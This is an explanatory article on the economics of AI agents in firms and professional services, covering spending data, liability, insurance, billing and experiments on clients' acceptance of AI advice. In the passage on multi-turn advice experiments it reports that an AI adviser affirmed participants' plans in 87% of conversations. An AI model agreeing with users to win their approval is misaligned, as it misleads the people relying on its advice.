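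Such firms are rare. Most of Ramp's top 1% are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, more than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026.

### Why a large bill doesn't make replacement expensive

Most of this money paid for AI that employees used while keeping their jobs. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Uber set its cap per employee, which implies that employees were using the tool. Ramp's headcount study, *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), found that firms hired more people after adopting AI.

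The timing of AI use also suggests that it still depends on people being at work. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that agents working around the clock would use about as many tokens on a weekend day as on a weekday. If use were even, Sunday would account for 14% of the week's tokens. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card payments. Spending at the top 1% of firms also dipped in August. Ramp suggests this was partly because engineers were on holiday, which wouldn't matter much if agents had replaced them.

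The weekly pattern doesn't prove that a person supervises the work, though. An agent that answers customers' questions is busiest when customers are at work, and an agent that reviews code runs only after someone has written some. Medisetty reports that automated agents start a growing share of Uber's sessions and that people review the results. Customer support, where agents may well do work instead of people, grew from 0.8% of Ramp's classified spending in June to 13.3% in October.

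When employees do use the AI, its cost is added to their pay, so whether it saves money depends on how much more they get done. Suppose an engineer costs $20,000 a month and uses $7,500 of AI. The firm breaks even if the engineer's output rises by 37.5%. A 50% rise makes each unit of output 8% cheaper, while a 25% rise makes it 10% more expensive. These figures don't show what it would cost for an agent to do the job without the engineer.

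Dividing the AI bill by the number of employees can also make successful replacement look expensive, because the same bill is spread over fewer people. Axios quotes Amos Bar-Joseph, the head of a start-up called Swan AI, who boasted about its Anthropic bill because the company was growing without adding staff. A company like that might have four employees and a $40,000 monthly AI bill, or $10,000 per employee. If it would otherwise need twelve more people at $13,000 a month each, AI would save it a net $116,000 a month.

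Some of the bill may be for tokens used by the firm's customers rather than its staff. A company that sells an AI product has to buy tokens for its customers to use, and Ramp's headline figure doesn't separate customer use from staff use.

### Whether output rose with the spending

Payment records don't show whether the money was well spent. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that the company couldn't yet connect its use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers, according to Fortune. In The Information's account of the same interview, he added that without such a link the costs become "harder to justify".

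Uber had also encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how the company ranked software engineers by their AI use. An engineer could rise in such a ranking by running an agent on a pointless task, so part of the bill reflects the ranking rather than the cost of useful work.

Uber's later savings suggest how much waste there was. According to Medisetty, weekly requests to agents grew 9.4 times between February and August, while total spending stayed roughly stable from April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. In one test, an agent fetched 50 rows from a wide database table and used 1.43 million tokens, because all the data went into its context. When a script handled the data and returned only a summary, the same query used 900 tokens.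 At GPT-5.5's input price, the first query would cost about $7 and the second about half a cent.

Cheaper requests don't show that Uber gets more from its engineers. Agents now account for more than 70% of its proposed code changes, but that share doesn't measure their value. Medisetty's team also tracks the cost of each accepted change and how often engineers have to undo one, which comes much closer to measuring the cost per accepted result. Those measures could show whether the code was worth paying for, but not whether it led to better features for customers.

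Other firms have been reluctant to pay for the most capable models. A month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers bought. Ramp concludes that for most customers, the extra performance wasn't worth the price. They may also have had little work that a cheaper model couldn't do.

AI spending can affect jobs even if agents can't replace anyone. The engineering institution IET quotes Macdonald as saying that Uber would have to weigh the cost of tokens "versus headcount". If nine engineers each reached the limits Uber set in the spring on two tools, their AI use would cost about as much as a tenth engineer's pay. A manager with a fixed budget might then leave the tenth position empty.

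## Why clients of professionals pay for a person

A law or accountancy firm that cuts costs with AI agents still has to sell the work. Most of its clients can't tell good advice from bad, so they rely on the person behind the advice. How much they would pay for advice without that person depends on why they want a person.

### Services that clients cannot judge

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways for an expert to exploit this. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment means doing more than the client needs, and overcharging means billing for more than the expert did. A tax adviser can overlook a relief worth thousands, set up a trust that serves no purpose, or bill ten hours for a letter that took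 two, and the client may be happy each time.

Clients therefore look for protection outside the service. A licence shows that the professional has passed an examination, and a regulator can revoke it. A reputation shows that earlier clients were satisfied, though they may have been no better at judging the work. A duty of care obliges the professional to meet a reasonable standard, and a client who loses money through a breach can sue.

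Laboratory markets suggest that liability matters most. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a version in which a client has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A client who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

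Without any rules, a selfish expert always supplies the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two advertised prices, *p*. The client's expected gain is then 0.5 × 10 − *p*, so with prices in whole numbers it isn't worth paying more than 3. At that price the client gains 2 and the expert 1. If the expert is liable for solving the problem, competition brings the price to 5, and the client gains 5 while the expert still gains 1 on average, which doubles the total gain from 3 to 6.

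Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran markets of this kind with 936 participants and found that liability made a crucial difference. Letting clients verify which treatment they had received or letting sellers build a reputation helped little at best. Erlei found that people avoided AI experts more than human ones only when the expert wasn't liable. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found that one-off markets made up entirely of AI agents mostly broke down without liability.

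The liability in these games is stronger than any a court can impose, because the rules prevent the expert from leaving the problem unsolved. A real client has to notice the error, prove negligence and find the money to sue.

### Four reasons for wanting a human

Clients may want a person because they expect better work, want someone to be accountable, value the relationship, or care about human involvement for its own sake. Better AI would not remove all of these reasons.

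Expected quality is the reason to pay for a person that better AI can most easily remove. A client who hires a lawyer because chatbots invent court cases will need another reason once chatbots stop inventing them. The change may be slow, though, because people who can't judge advice can't easily see that it has improved.

An agent can't be held accountable for its work, however good it is, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. But a company can guarantee the agent's work, and the guarantee costs less when the agent makes fewer errors. If an error costs $2,000, the guarantee costs an average of $200 per job for an agent that errs in one job in ten, and $2 for one that errs in one job in a thousand. Clients would still want someone to be accountable, but that could be a company with no professional on the job.

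Part of a professional's relationship with a client is knowledge about that client. An accountant who has worked for a family business for twenty years knows which brother really runs it, and an agent with good records could learn much of that. It is less clear whether an agent could talk a frightened investor out of selling everything in a crash.

A client who values a person's involvement for its own sake would refuse an AI agent even if it gave the same advice, came with the same guarantee and had equally good information about them. Better AI can't remove that reason for paying a person, though the preference may weaken as people get used to AI.

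Professional firms think accountability is a large part of what they sell. In interviews reported by Solon and McBurney, partners and senior managers at 11 firms said that clients pay for human insight, context and accountability, and that high fees are hard to justify if AI does most of the work. Many described a 20-60-20 rule, in which people do the first and last 20% of a task and AI does the middle 60%. These are sellers' views of their own product, so they are better evidence of how firms intend to use AI than of what clients want.

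### Who signs and who is liable

Some of the demand for a person comes from the law. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every pleading and motion for a client, and by signing certifies that they have made reasonable enquiries. In the UK, an individual must sign a company's audit report in their own name on behalf of the audit firm, although signing does not increase their own liability for damages. The rules for financial advice leave more room for machines. US investment advisers owe clients a duty of loyalty and care, but nobody has to sign each recommendation, and automated services have operated as registered advisers for years.

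Signing rules protect fewer jobs than they seem to, because they require one accountable person but not the team that used to work for that person. A partner who signs for the work of six juniors can sign for an agent's work, as long as the partner checks it properly.

Professional rules set out what proper checking involves. The American Bar Association (ABA), which writes the model rules that most states adapt, issued the main guidance on AI for US lawyers, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the AI they use but don't have to become experts in it. A commentary from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters describes most of the opinion as a reminder that lawyers' ordinary duties, including supervision, still apply.

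The firm also remains liable for an agent's work. The insurance broker WTW tells professional firms in *AI isn't just a tech issue* (2026) that a recommendation based on AI output is still their own advice. The firm therefore bears the loss when bad work reaches a client, which is *L* in the break-even rule, unless an insurer takes it on.

### Whether insurers cover AI errors

Professionals buy indemnity insurance, known in the US as errors and omissions cover, to pay legal fees, settlements and damages when clients sue. Many insurers used to cover AI errors because their technology and cyber policies didn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick says insurers moved away from this "silent AI" cover ahead of the 2026 renewals. Each type of policy now has its own restrictions, so there can be claims that none of them covers.

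Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* reports that insurers including AIG and WR Berkley have sought regulators' approval for policy wording that in some cases excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Approval doesn't mean that an insurer will use the wording, but Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that Berkley has already added absolute AI exclusions to its errors and omissions cover.

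Most law firms don't seem to face such exclusions yet. Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that brokers had seen some sweeping ones on lawyers' policies and expected more. A firm that loses its cover may be able to buy it elsewhere. Ross (2026) describes Testudo, a start-up backed by Lloyd's of London that insures AI risks as traditional insurers pull back.

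An exclusion can cost more than an agent saves. In the running example, the firm with the better checker saves $62.20 per job. If one job in 10,000 leads to a $1 million claim that the insurer won't pay, the average cost is $100 per job, and a small firm may not survive the claim. A person could make the same mistake, but the policy would cover the claim. Wording as broad as "any actual or alleged use" would also exclude claims against a lawyer who had carefully checked an AI draft, so it discourages augmentation as much as substitution.

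### What two errors cost

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that reply ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

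In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada, ruled for Moffatt because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

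Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. It also spent staff time on months of emails and on the case. If a chatbot saves C$5 on each question it answers in place of an employee, the savings from 163 questions cover the award. Few customers would pursue such a small sum, so the threat of a claim gives a company little reason to check a chatbot's minor answers.

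The ruling is a limited guide to other cases. As Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. It also rested on negligence, so a company that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a defence. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and the chatbot was probably much simpler than today's agents.

Deloitte's Australian firm paid far more for errors in a small part of a large job. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The finished report cited academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

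A welfare academic, not the department, noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department in August 2025, after it had paid the final instalment. Buyers of a credence good usually have trouble judging its quality even after they receive it, and this government department did too, although it had asked for the highest level of quality assurance.

Letters that the department later released show how Deloitte used AI. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use it to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and told Australia's finance department that this had probably contributed to the errors. It acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors (Newsday, 2025).

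Deloitte refunded its final instalment of A$97,587.11 after the department demanded it back. The refund was about 22% of the contract, or roughly US$63,000, enough to pay for about 800 hours of work at the US professional rate of $78.10 an hour. Checking the references by hand would have taken days. Deloitte also reviewed the work under its chief risk officer and reissued the report. Deloitte stood by its findings, and the department agreed that the substance was unchanged.

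Deloitte refunded the money after a letter, without a lawsuit. A government that awards many consulting contracts has leverage that an airline passenger lacks. But being able to sue Deloitte is worth less to a client because the amount it could recover in court is capped. Deloitte's letters carry a notice that a scheme under Australian professional standards law limits its liability.

### What clients tell surveys

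McKinsey's *The looming advisor shortage in US wealth management* reports a survey of US households with at least $500,000 to invest. Almost 80% said they preferred a human adviser at a premium of at least 0.5% of their investments a year to a customised digital service that cost about 0.1%. On $500,000, the digital service costs about $500 a year and the premium is at least $2,500. Some 29% of the households were willing to pay a premium of at least $5,000.

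This is weaker evidence than it seems. McKinsey advises wealth managers, and its article doesn't give the number of households. The survey data end in 2023, so people were comparing an adviser with much weaker software than today's. Respondents also didn't have to pay the $2,500, and we can't tell from their answers which of the four reasons they had. McKinsey's *The signal in the sell-off* (2026) restates the finding as nearly 80% who "still prefer a human relationship", without mentioning price.

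The fees clients actually pay are more convincing evidence. According to the same article, clients with more than $1 million have paid a steady fee of about 104 basis points since 2019, about ten times the price of the digital service in the survey. Some of these clients may never have compared prices, but others have stayed even though they have had years to leave.

Other surveys also find that most clients want a person, though the share depends on the question. McKinsey surveyed investors in Europe for *Five client-led shifts reshaping European wealth management* and customers in Hong Kong for *How AI Is Reshaping What Clients Expect from Financial Advisors*. EMARKETER's *AI is becoming table stakes for wealth management* covers a survey by Bank of America, and InvestmentNews' *Workers still want a human touch in financial advice despite digital surge* covers one by UBS. Both banks employ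 advisers. Vanguard, which sells human and automated advice, published *Quantifying the investor’s view on the value of human and robo-advice* (2022).

| Sponsor | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, Europe | About 5,500 investors | 17% of affluent, 22% of private and 36% of high-net-worth clients are comfortable with fully digital platforms without assistance |
| McKinsey, Hong Kong | Buyers of life, health and wealth products | About 80% rely mainly on human advisers; 50% use AI before financial decisions |
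| Bank of America | Affluent Gen Z and millennial investors | 65% prefer advice from a human; 87% are comfortable with advisers using AI |
| UBS | 2,000 US employees with at least $5,000 to invest | Nearly half prefer a professional; another third want a mix of human and digital |
| Vanguard | More than 1,500 US investors who already had an adviser or a digital service | More than 90% of those with a human adviser would not consider switching to digital |

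The Bank of America result suggests that many clients want to deal with a person but don't mind if AI does much of the work. A firm could then keep its advisers and automate the work that supports them. In Europe the richest clients were the most comfortable without a person, which counts against the idea that human advice will survive mainly as a luxury.

Vanguard also asked clients how much advice added to their annual performance. On average, they estimated 5% for human advice and 3% for digital advice. Clients can't observe what they would have earned without the advice, so these estimates measure their trust in it rather than its quality.

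A survey of 2,000 US consumers in LEX Reception's *The People Advantage* deserves little weight. It found that 84% prefer to speak to a real person when they contact a law firm, but the sponsor sells human receptionists to law firms, and the question is about who answers the phone rather than who does the legal work.

### Clients who ask for the saving

Clients who want a person may still expect to pay less when that person uses AI. KPMG, one of the world's largest audit firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to switch to another firm, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025.

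In the running example, a 14% cut in the $400 price would pass $56 of the firm's $62.20 saving on to the client. But KPMG's discount may not have been entirely due to AI, because KPMG also argued that its accounts were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well. The discount also wasn't typical. A survey published in November 2025 found that average audit fees had risen in every European country but one.

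KPMG claimed only that an audit with AI cost less to produce, not that it was worth less. A firm can answer doubts about value with a guarantee or a named partner, but neither helps when the client knows the work has become cheaper to do and can get a quote from a competitor.

Firms report similar pressure from other clients. Teamwork.com surveyed more than 1,000 senior business leaders, and 33% believed that clients now see AI as a way to do the work themselves (Salmon, 2026, *AI prompts clients to question expert fees, report finds*). Teamwork.com sells software to such firms, and the figure measures what these leaders think about clients, not how many clients have left.

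Standard advice is probably the most likely to shift to AI. In Financial Planning's *The 'mass affluent' are losing their allure for wealth managers navigating AI*, McKinsey's Debasish Patnaik said that clients below the very rich now get "something close to private-banking quality from AI". This seems to conflict with the 80% finding, but both can be true if clients want a person's help with a divorce or retirement but not with choosing an index fund.

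Many people use AI for tasks they would not have hired anyone to do. Erlei cites consumer reports in which 62–74% of younger US adults use generative AI to manage their finances, and presumably few of them would otherwise have hired an adviser. For these people the alternative to AI is no advice, so a mediocre answer may be an improvement and no professional loses a fee. But they also have no professional to sue if the answer is wrong. Moffatt claimed C$880 without a lawyer, and legal fees would quickly have exceeded that amount.

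### How billing decides who gains

A firm that charges by the hour sells fewer hours when it works faster. Suppose a lawyer takes five hours to draft a pleading, and the firm charges $400 an hour and pays the lawyer $150 an hour. The firm bills $2,000 and keeps $1,250 after paying the lawyer. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes giving instructions and 75 minutes checking the draft. Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers who bill by the hour to bill for their actual time, so the firm bills $600 for those 90 minutes.

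If the lawyer has nothing else to do in the other three and a half hours, the firm still pays $750 for the five hours and loses $150. If the lawyer fills them with other work at the same rate, the firm earns $2,000, as it did before, and the client gets the whole saving. To earn $2,000 from the pleading alone, the firm would have to charge $1,333 an hour.

Firms that bill by the hour therefore have little reason to automate work clients already pay for, unless a competitor does it first. They gain more from automating work they can't bill for, such as preparing a pitch. *The $2 hot dog strategy* (Yu, 2026) quotes the Thomson Reuters Institute's view that the billable hour "may be long past its expiration date".

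Wealth managers have the opposite incentive because they charge a percentage of the client's assets, so the fee stays the same if an agent prepares a financial plan in minutes. McKinsey expects most of the benefit to go to the provider as lower costs and spare capacity. Investors seem less sure that fees won't fall. Listed wealth managers lost more than $20 billion in market value in the first trading session after the company Altruist launched an AI tool for tax planning.

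With a flat fee, the firm could charge $2,000 for the pleading and sell the three and a half hours it saved to someone else. The ABA warns that charging the same flat fee with AI as without it may be unreasonable. A fee of $1,300 would split the saving equally between the firm and the client.

LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* criticises this part of the opinion. One objection is that a lawyer who charges a flat fee bears the loss when a case takes longer than expected, and so has less reason to offer one if they can't keep the gain when a case goes faster. This matters most for small claims, where clients need to know the price in advance. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour could take on a claim like Moffatt's for $200 if using AI cut the work to half an hour.

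## Experiments on whether clients accept AI

Many clients say they want a human adviser, and many keep paying for one, but this doesn't show whether they would refuse an AI that did the same work. Researchers can test that more directly by giving all participants the same text and changing only who they think wrote it, or by randomly assigning participants to a person or an AI and watching what they do.

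### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in a 2015 paper on how people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

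Whether people accept advice from an algorithm depends on the circumstances. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, reviews the research and notes that people welcome algorithmic advice in some fields, drop it quickly after an error, and resist it for tasks they consider subjective. A client might trust software to calculate a tax bill until it gets one wrong, but never trust it to judge whether a business partner is honest.

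Also in 2019, Luo and others found that customers bought much less when a chatbot disclosed at the start of a sales call that it was a chatbot. All of these results come from before ChatGPT, when few customers had held a useful conversation with a machine.

### Ratings, prices and choices

Experiments measure acceptance in several ways, and the results often conflict. Ratings are free to give, so people can use them to express what they think they ought to value, whereas paying for a service costs them money. When people choose between a person and an AI, the choice can also depend on any other difference between the two, such as how long each takes to reply.

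To find out what people would really pay, researchers often use a method that gives participants no reason to lie. Participants state the most they would pay for a product, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than their stated maximum, they buy the product at that price. Otherwise they keep their money. For example, if someone values a product at 20 cents, saying 10 could make them miss the chance to buy it for 15, and saying 30 could make them pay 25.

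*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how far ratings and behaviour can diverge. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

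Participants trusted the AI much more than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, so the average trust rating for the AI was higher than about 82% of the ratings for human advisers. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and chance could explain the differences.

The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust an accountant. The AI also wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. It affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, while the human advisers did so in 47%. Clients may rate an adviser highly for agreeing with them, even though agreement is a poor reason to pay for advice.

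### When only the label changes

*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in ratings. All 654 participants read the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had. They stopped the story at a decisive moment and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

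People who thought an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the amounts they would pay differed by only 0.2 cents (1.1%), and the time they would work differed by only 1.7%. Even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, offers did not differ significantly.

The contrast between ratings and payment in this experiment is less clear than it looks. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an extra 4.8 cents of payment, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a fall of about 1.3 cents, or 7%. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 2 cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a discount of that size. Participants were also halfway through the story when they named their price, and a client who wouldn't start a story by an AI might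 still pay to learn how it ends.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested both the product and the label, with 1,025 people and more than 1,600 simple computer games. Human designers, including 180 who work in creative jobs, spent three rounds telling an AI coding agent how to improve a basic game. For other games, an AI wrote the instructions by itself in a single message, without trying the result. Players then said how much they would pay to play the new game instead of the basic one.

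In the first study, players would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateur designers. Games by the professionals also sold for less than the AI's, although the professionals had predicted, before seeing the AI's idea, that their own would be worth 17 cents more than the AI's. This is a reason to be careful with what professional firms say about how much clients value human insight.

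Labeling games as designed by a human or an AI barely changed the difference in price between them. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human designers' games without labels, and 6.0 cents more with them. Players couldn't tell the two apart without labels, and those who saw labels remembered them correctly 93% of the time, so they had noticed them. However, the margin of error on the 0.8-cent change is about 6 cents, so players could still have a moderate preference for human work. Every human designer also used an AI to write the code, so the experiment compared two degrees of AI involvement rather than AI with purely human work.

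Labeling a reply as human or AI matters more when people want someone to care about them. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports on nine studies by Rubin and colleagues (2025), in which more than 6,000 participants shared a personal emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had. Those participants found the same messages more empathic than the others did.

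The size of the gap depended on what the message offered. The label made hardly any difference when the message mainly showed an understanding of the person's feelings, but people valued a message that claimed to share those feelings, or to care about them, more highly if they thought it came from a human. Many chose to wait for a person's reply rather than get an immediate one from an AI. Some chose to wait even when the person would only read their message and not reply.

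Sympathy is worth less if nobody feels it, while a game is just as playable whoever designed it. Professional services include both kinds of work. A client probably cares little who drafted the standard clauses of a lease, but a good deal about who is on the phone when a divorce settlement falls apart. A firm that wants to use agents without losing fees therefore has good reason to start with routine drafting.

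### What makes people switch

An AI adviser sometimes has an advantage because it is not a person. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes experiments by So, Sussman and Yang. When the researchers described a human and an AI adviser as equally competent, most participants preferred the human and would pay more for one. This reversed when the problem was embarrassing.

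In one experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, others from frivolous spending. Most people in the medical bills group wanted to explain the debt to a person, while most in the frivolous spending group preferred to explain it to an AI. In another experiment, with 744 people, participants were more inclined to use the AI when told it was more skilled than the human adviser, even if they had nothing embarrassing to discuss.

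These situations were imagined, but in a third experiment people described an embarrassing problem of their own and earned more for disclosing more. They justified their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a person and 15% when writing to an AI. Excuses may lead an adviser to diagnose the wrong problem, so an AI could give better advice as well as make clients more comfortable. It would lose that advantage if clients thought staff would read the conversation later, as staff do when a firm checks its agent's work.

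High-status customers dislike chatbots the most, according to *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like “just another customer”* (Kragh, 2025). Researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) ran studies with more than 4,000 US bank and airline customers. Those in the top tiers resented chatbots even when their problem was solved, because being served by one made them feel ordinary. Calling a chatbot "personalized", "premium" or "highly rated" reduced the negative reaction by up to a third.

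This seems to contradict McKinsey's European survey, in which the richest investors were the most comfortable without human help. One likely explanation is that wealth is different from status in a loyalty scheme. An airline that sells a platinum card with its own telephone line is selling access to a person, so replacing that person with a chatbot takes away something the customer has paid for. A rich investor who only wanted low fees and a good app loses nothing by going without human help.

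Human advisers may also be less welcoming to clients who use AI. In Monash University's *Revealed*, Gerri Spassova describes research on financial and travel advisers. Participants in one experiment imagined spending an hour planning a trip for a client who then booked it through another agent. When the client came back months later, participants were less willing to spend time on them if the other agent had been an AI. Spassova explains that advisers feel insulted at being put in the same category as an AI.

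The experiment measured what people said they would do in an imagined job, so it isn't evidence that working advisers put in less effort. The researchers report that the effect persists even when a client uses AI only for background information, and Spassova advises clients not to mention using it. But a client who hides the AI's objections to a plan can't ask the adviser to answer them.

### A bank that added a person to the AI's advice

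For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked in 2021 with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a borrower would default, and it was right 73% of the time. Customers didn't talk to the model.

Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, before and after seeing the model's risk rating. Their final recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time and were about as accurate. The researchers used the bankers' most common final recommendation for each loan as the human-AI advice.

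Research assistants recruited customers at two of the bank's branches, and the final sample was 130 people. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, first without advice and then with it. At least a tenth of the participants would receive the actual payout from one of their decisions. One group received the AI's advice, another received the human-AI advice, and a third group received the human-AI advice but was told only about the banker's involvement.

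On the four loans for which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, a banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice, after adjusting for differences between customers and in the advice itself. The effect was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the result for safer loans could be due to chance.

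Customers who didn't know that the banker had used AI followed the advice about as often as those who knew, so they seem to have responded to the presence of a person rather than to a belief that a banker and an AI were better together. In a later online experiment, Yang and colleagues told both groups that the advice was right about 70% of the time, and concluded that people followed the banker's advice more because they felt more emotional trust in it.

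The bank's customers also earned an estimated 45% more when a banker was involved. That figure exaggerates the gain in euros because the calculation uses logarithms, which give a lost investment a very large weight. If a default wipes out the whole €100, avoiding one more default in about twelve decisions would produce the same 45% but add only about €8 per decision. The extra trust raised earnings because seven of the ten recommendations were right, and it would have lowered them if the advice had been bad.

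The most important result for a firm is that the bankers needed only about ten minutes for ten loans. At the professional rate of $78.10 an hour, each recommendation costs about $1.30, and it can serve every customer who considers that loan. The main comparison involved only 87 customers, none of whom paid for the advice, so it can't show what they would have paid for the banker. But it suggests that a firm could have a machine do most of the analysis and still keep much of the benefit of a person. Customers might react differently if they knew the banker had spent only a minute on the recommendation.

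### Job applicants who could choose an AI

The largest experiment involves job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. Applicants knew that a human recruiter would always make the hiring decision.

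Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those a person interviewed, a relative increase of 12%. The applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

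| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Offers that applicants accepted | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| Would recommend the company, out of 10 | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The differences in accepted offers and in recommendations could both be due to chance. Applicants did find the AI interview less natural. About 5% ended it because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in another 7% of interviews.

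Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among walk-ins. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the AI could interview them at any time, even straight after the invitation. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives two other possible reasons, which are that applicants may have thought the AI was fairer or preferred its more standardised questions. Clients offered an AI tonight or a person next Tuesday will have similarly mixed motives. The firm can learn that most of them will take the AI without knowing which motive is strongest, but it needs to know this if it plans to offer both at the same speed.

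The applicants who chose a person did better in the language and analytical tests. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes related research on what such a choice reveals about an applicant. Similarly, if a firm lets its clients choose and those who pick a human adviser are more profitable, the adviser may not be the reason.

Applicants differ from clients because they pay nothing, want something from the company, and could lose a job opportunity by refusing. Interviews for customer service jobs are also more standardised than most professional advice. But the experiment shows that disclosing the use of AI doesn't have to drive people away, even though it did in the sales calls that Luo and others studied. Job applicants have more reason to keep talking than people who answer unwanted sales calls. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment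 company.

### Which jobs Americans would hand to AI

Some people may refuse AI however well it performs. Friis and Riley (2025) tried to measure how common this is by asking 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated a selection of occupations twice, first for today's AI and then for an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people.

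Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with a better, cheaper AI. Their objections to automating the additional 28% were therefore about performance or cost, and would fade as AI improved. They found the use of AI morally repugnant in 12% of occupations. In the remaining 30% or so, they didn't find it repugnant but still didn't support automation, even with the better, cheaper AI.

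*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on a blog about market design, lists the occupations at both ends of the moral scale, which runs from 1 to 7. These are some of them:

| Occupation | Moral objection to AI (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.9 |
| Childcare staff | 5.9 |
| Family and marriage therapists | 5.6 |
| Administrative judges and hearing officers | 5.6 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.5 |
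| Transport planners | 2.4 |
| Search marketing specialists | 2.3 |
| File clerks | 2.2 |

The highest-scoring occupations involve caring for people, guiding their beliefs or deciding their cases. A law firm does little of this when it drafts contracts and rather more when it represents a parent in a custody dispute. People don't seem to want to protect expertise itself, since biostatisticians, who need years of training, score almost as low as file clerks.

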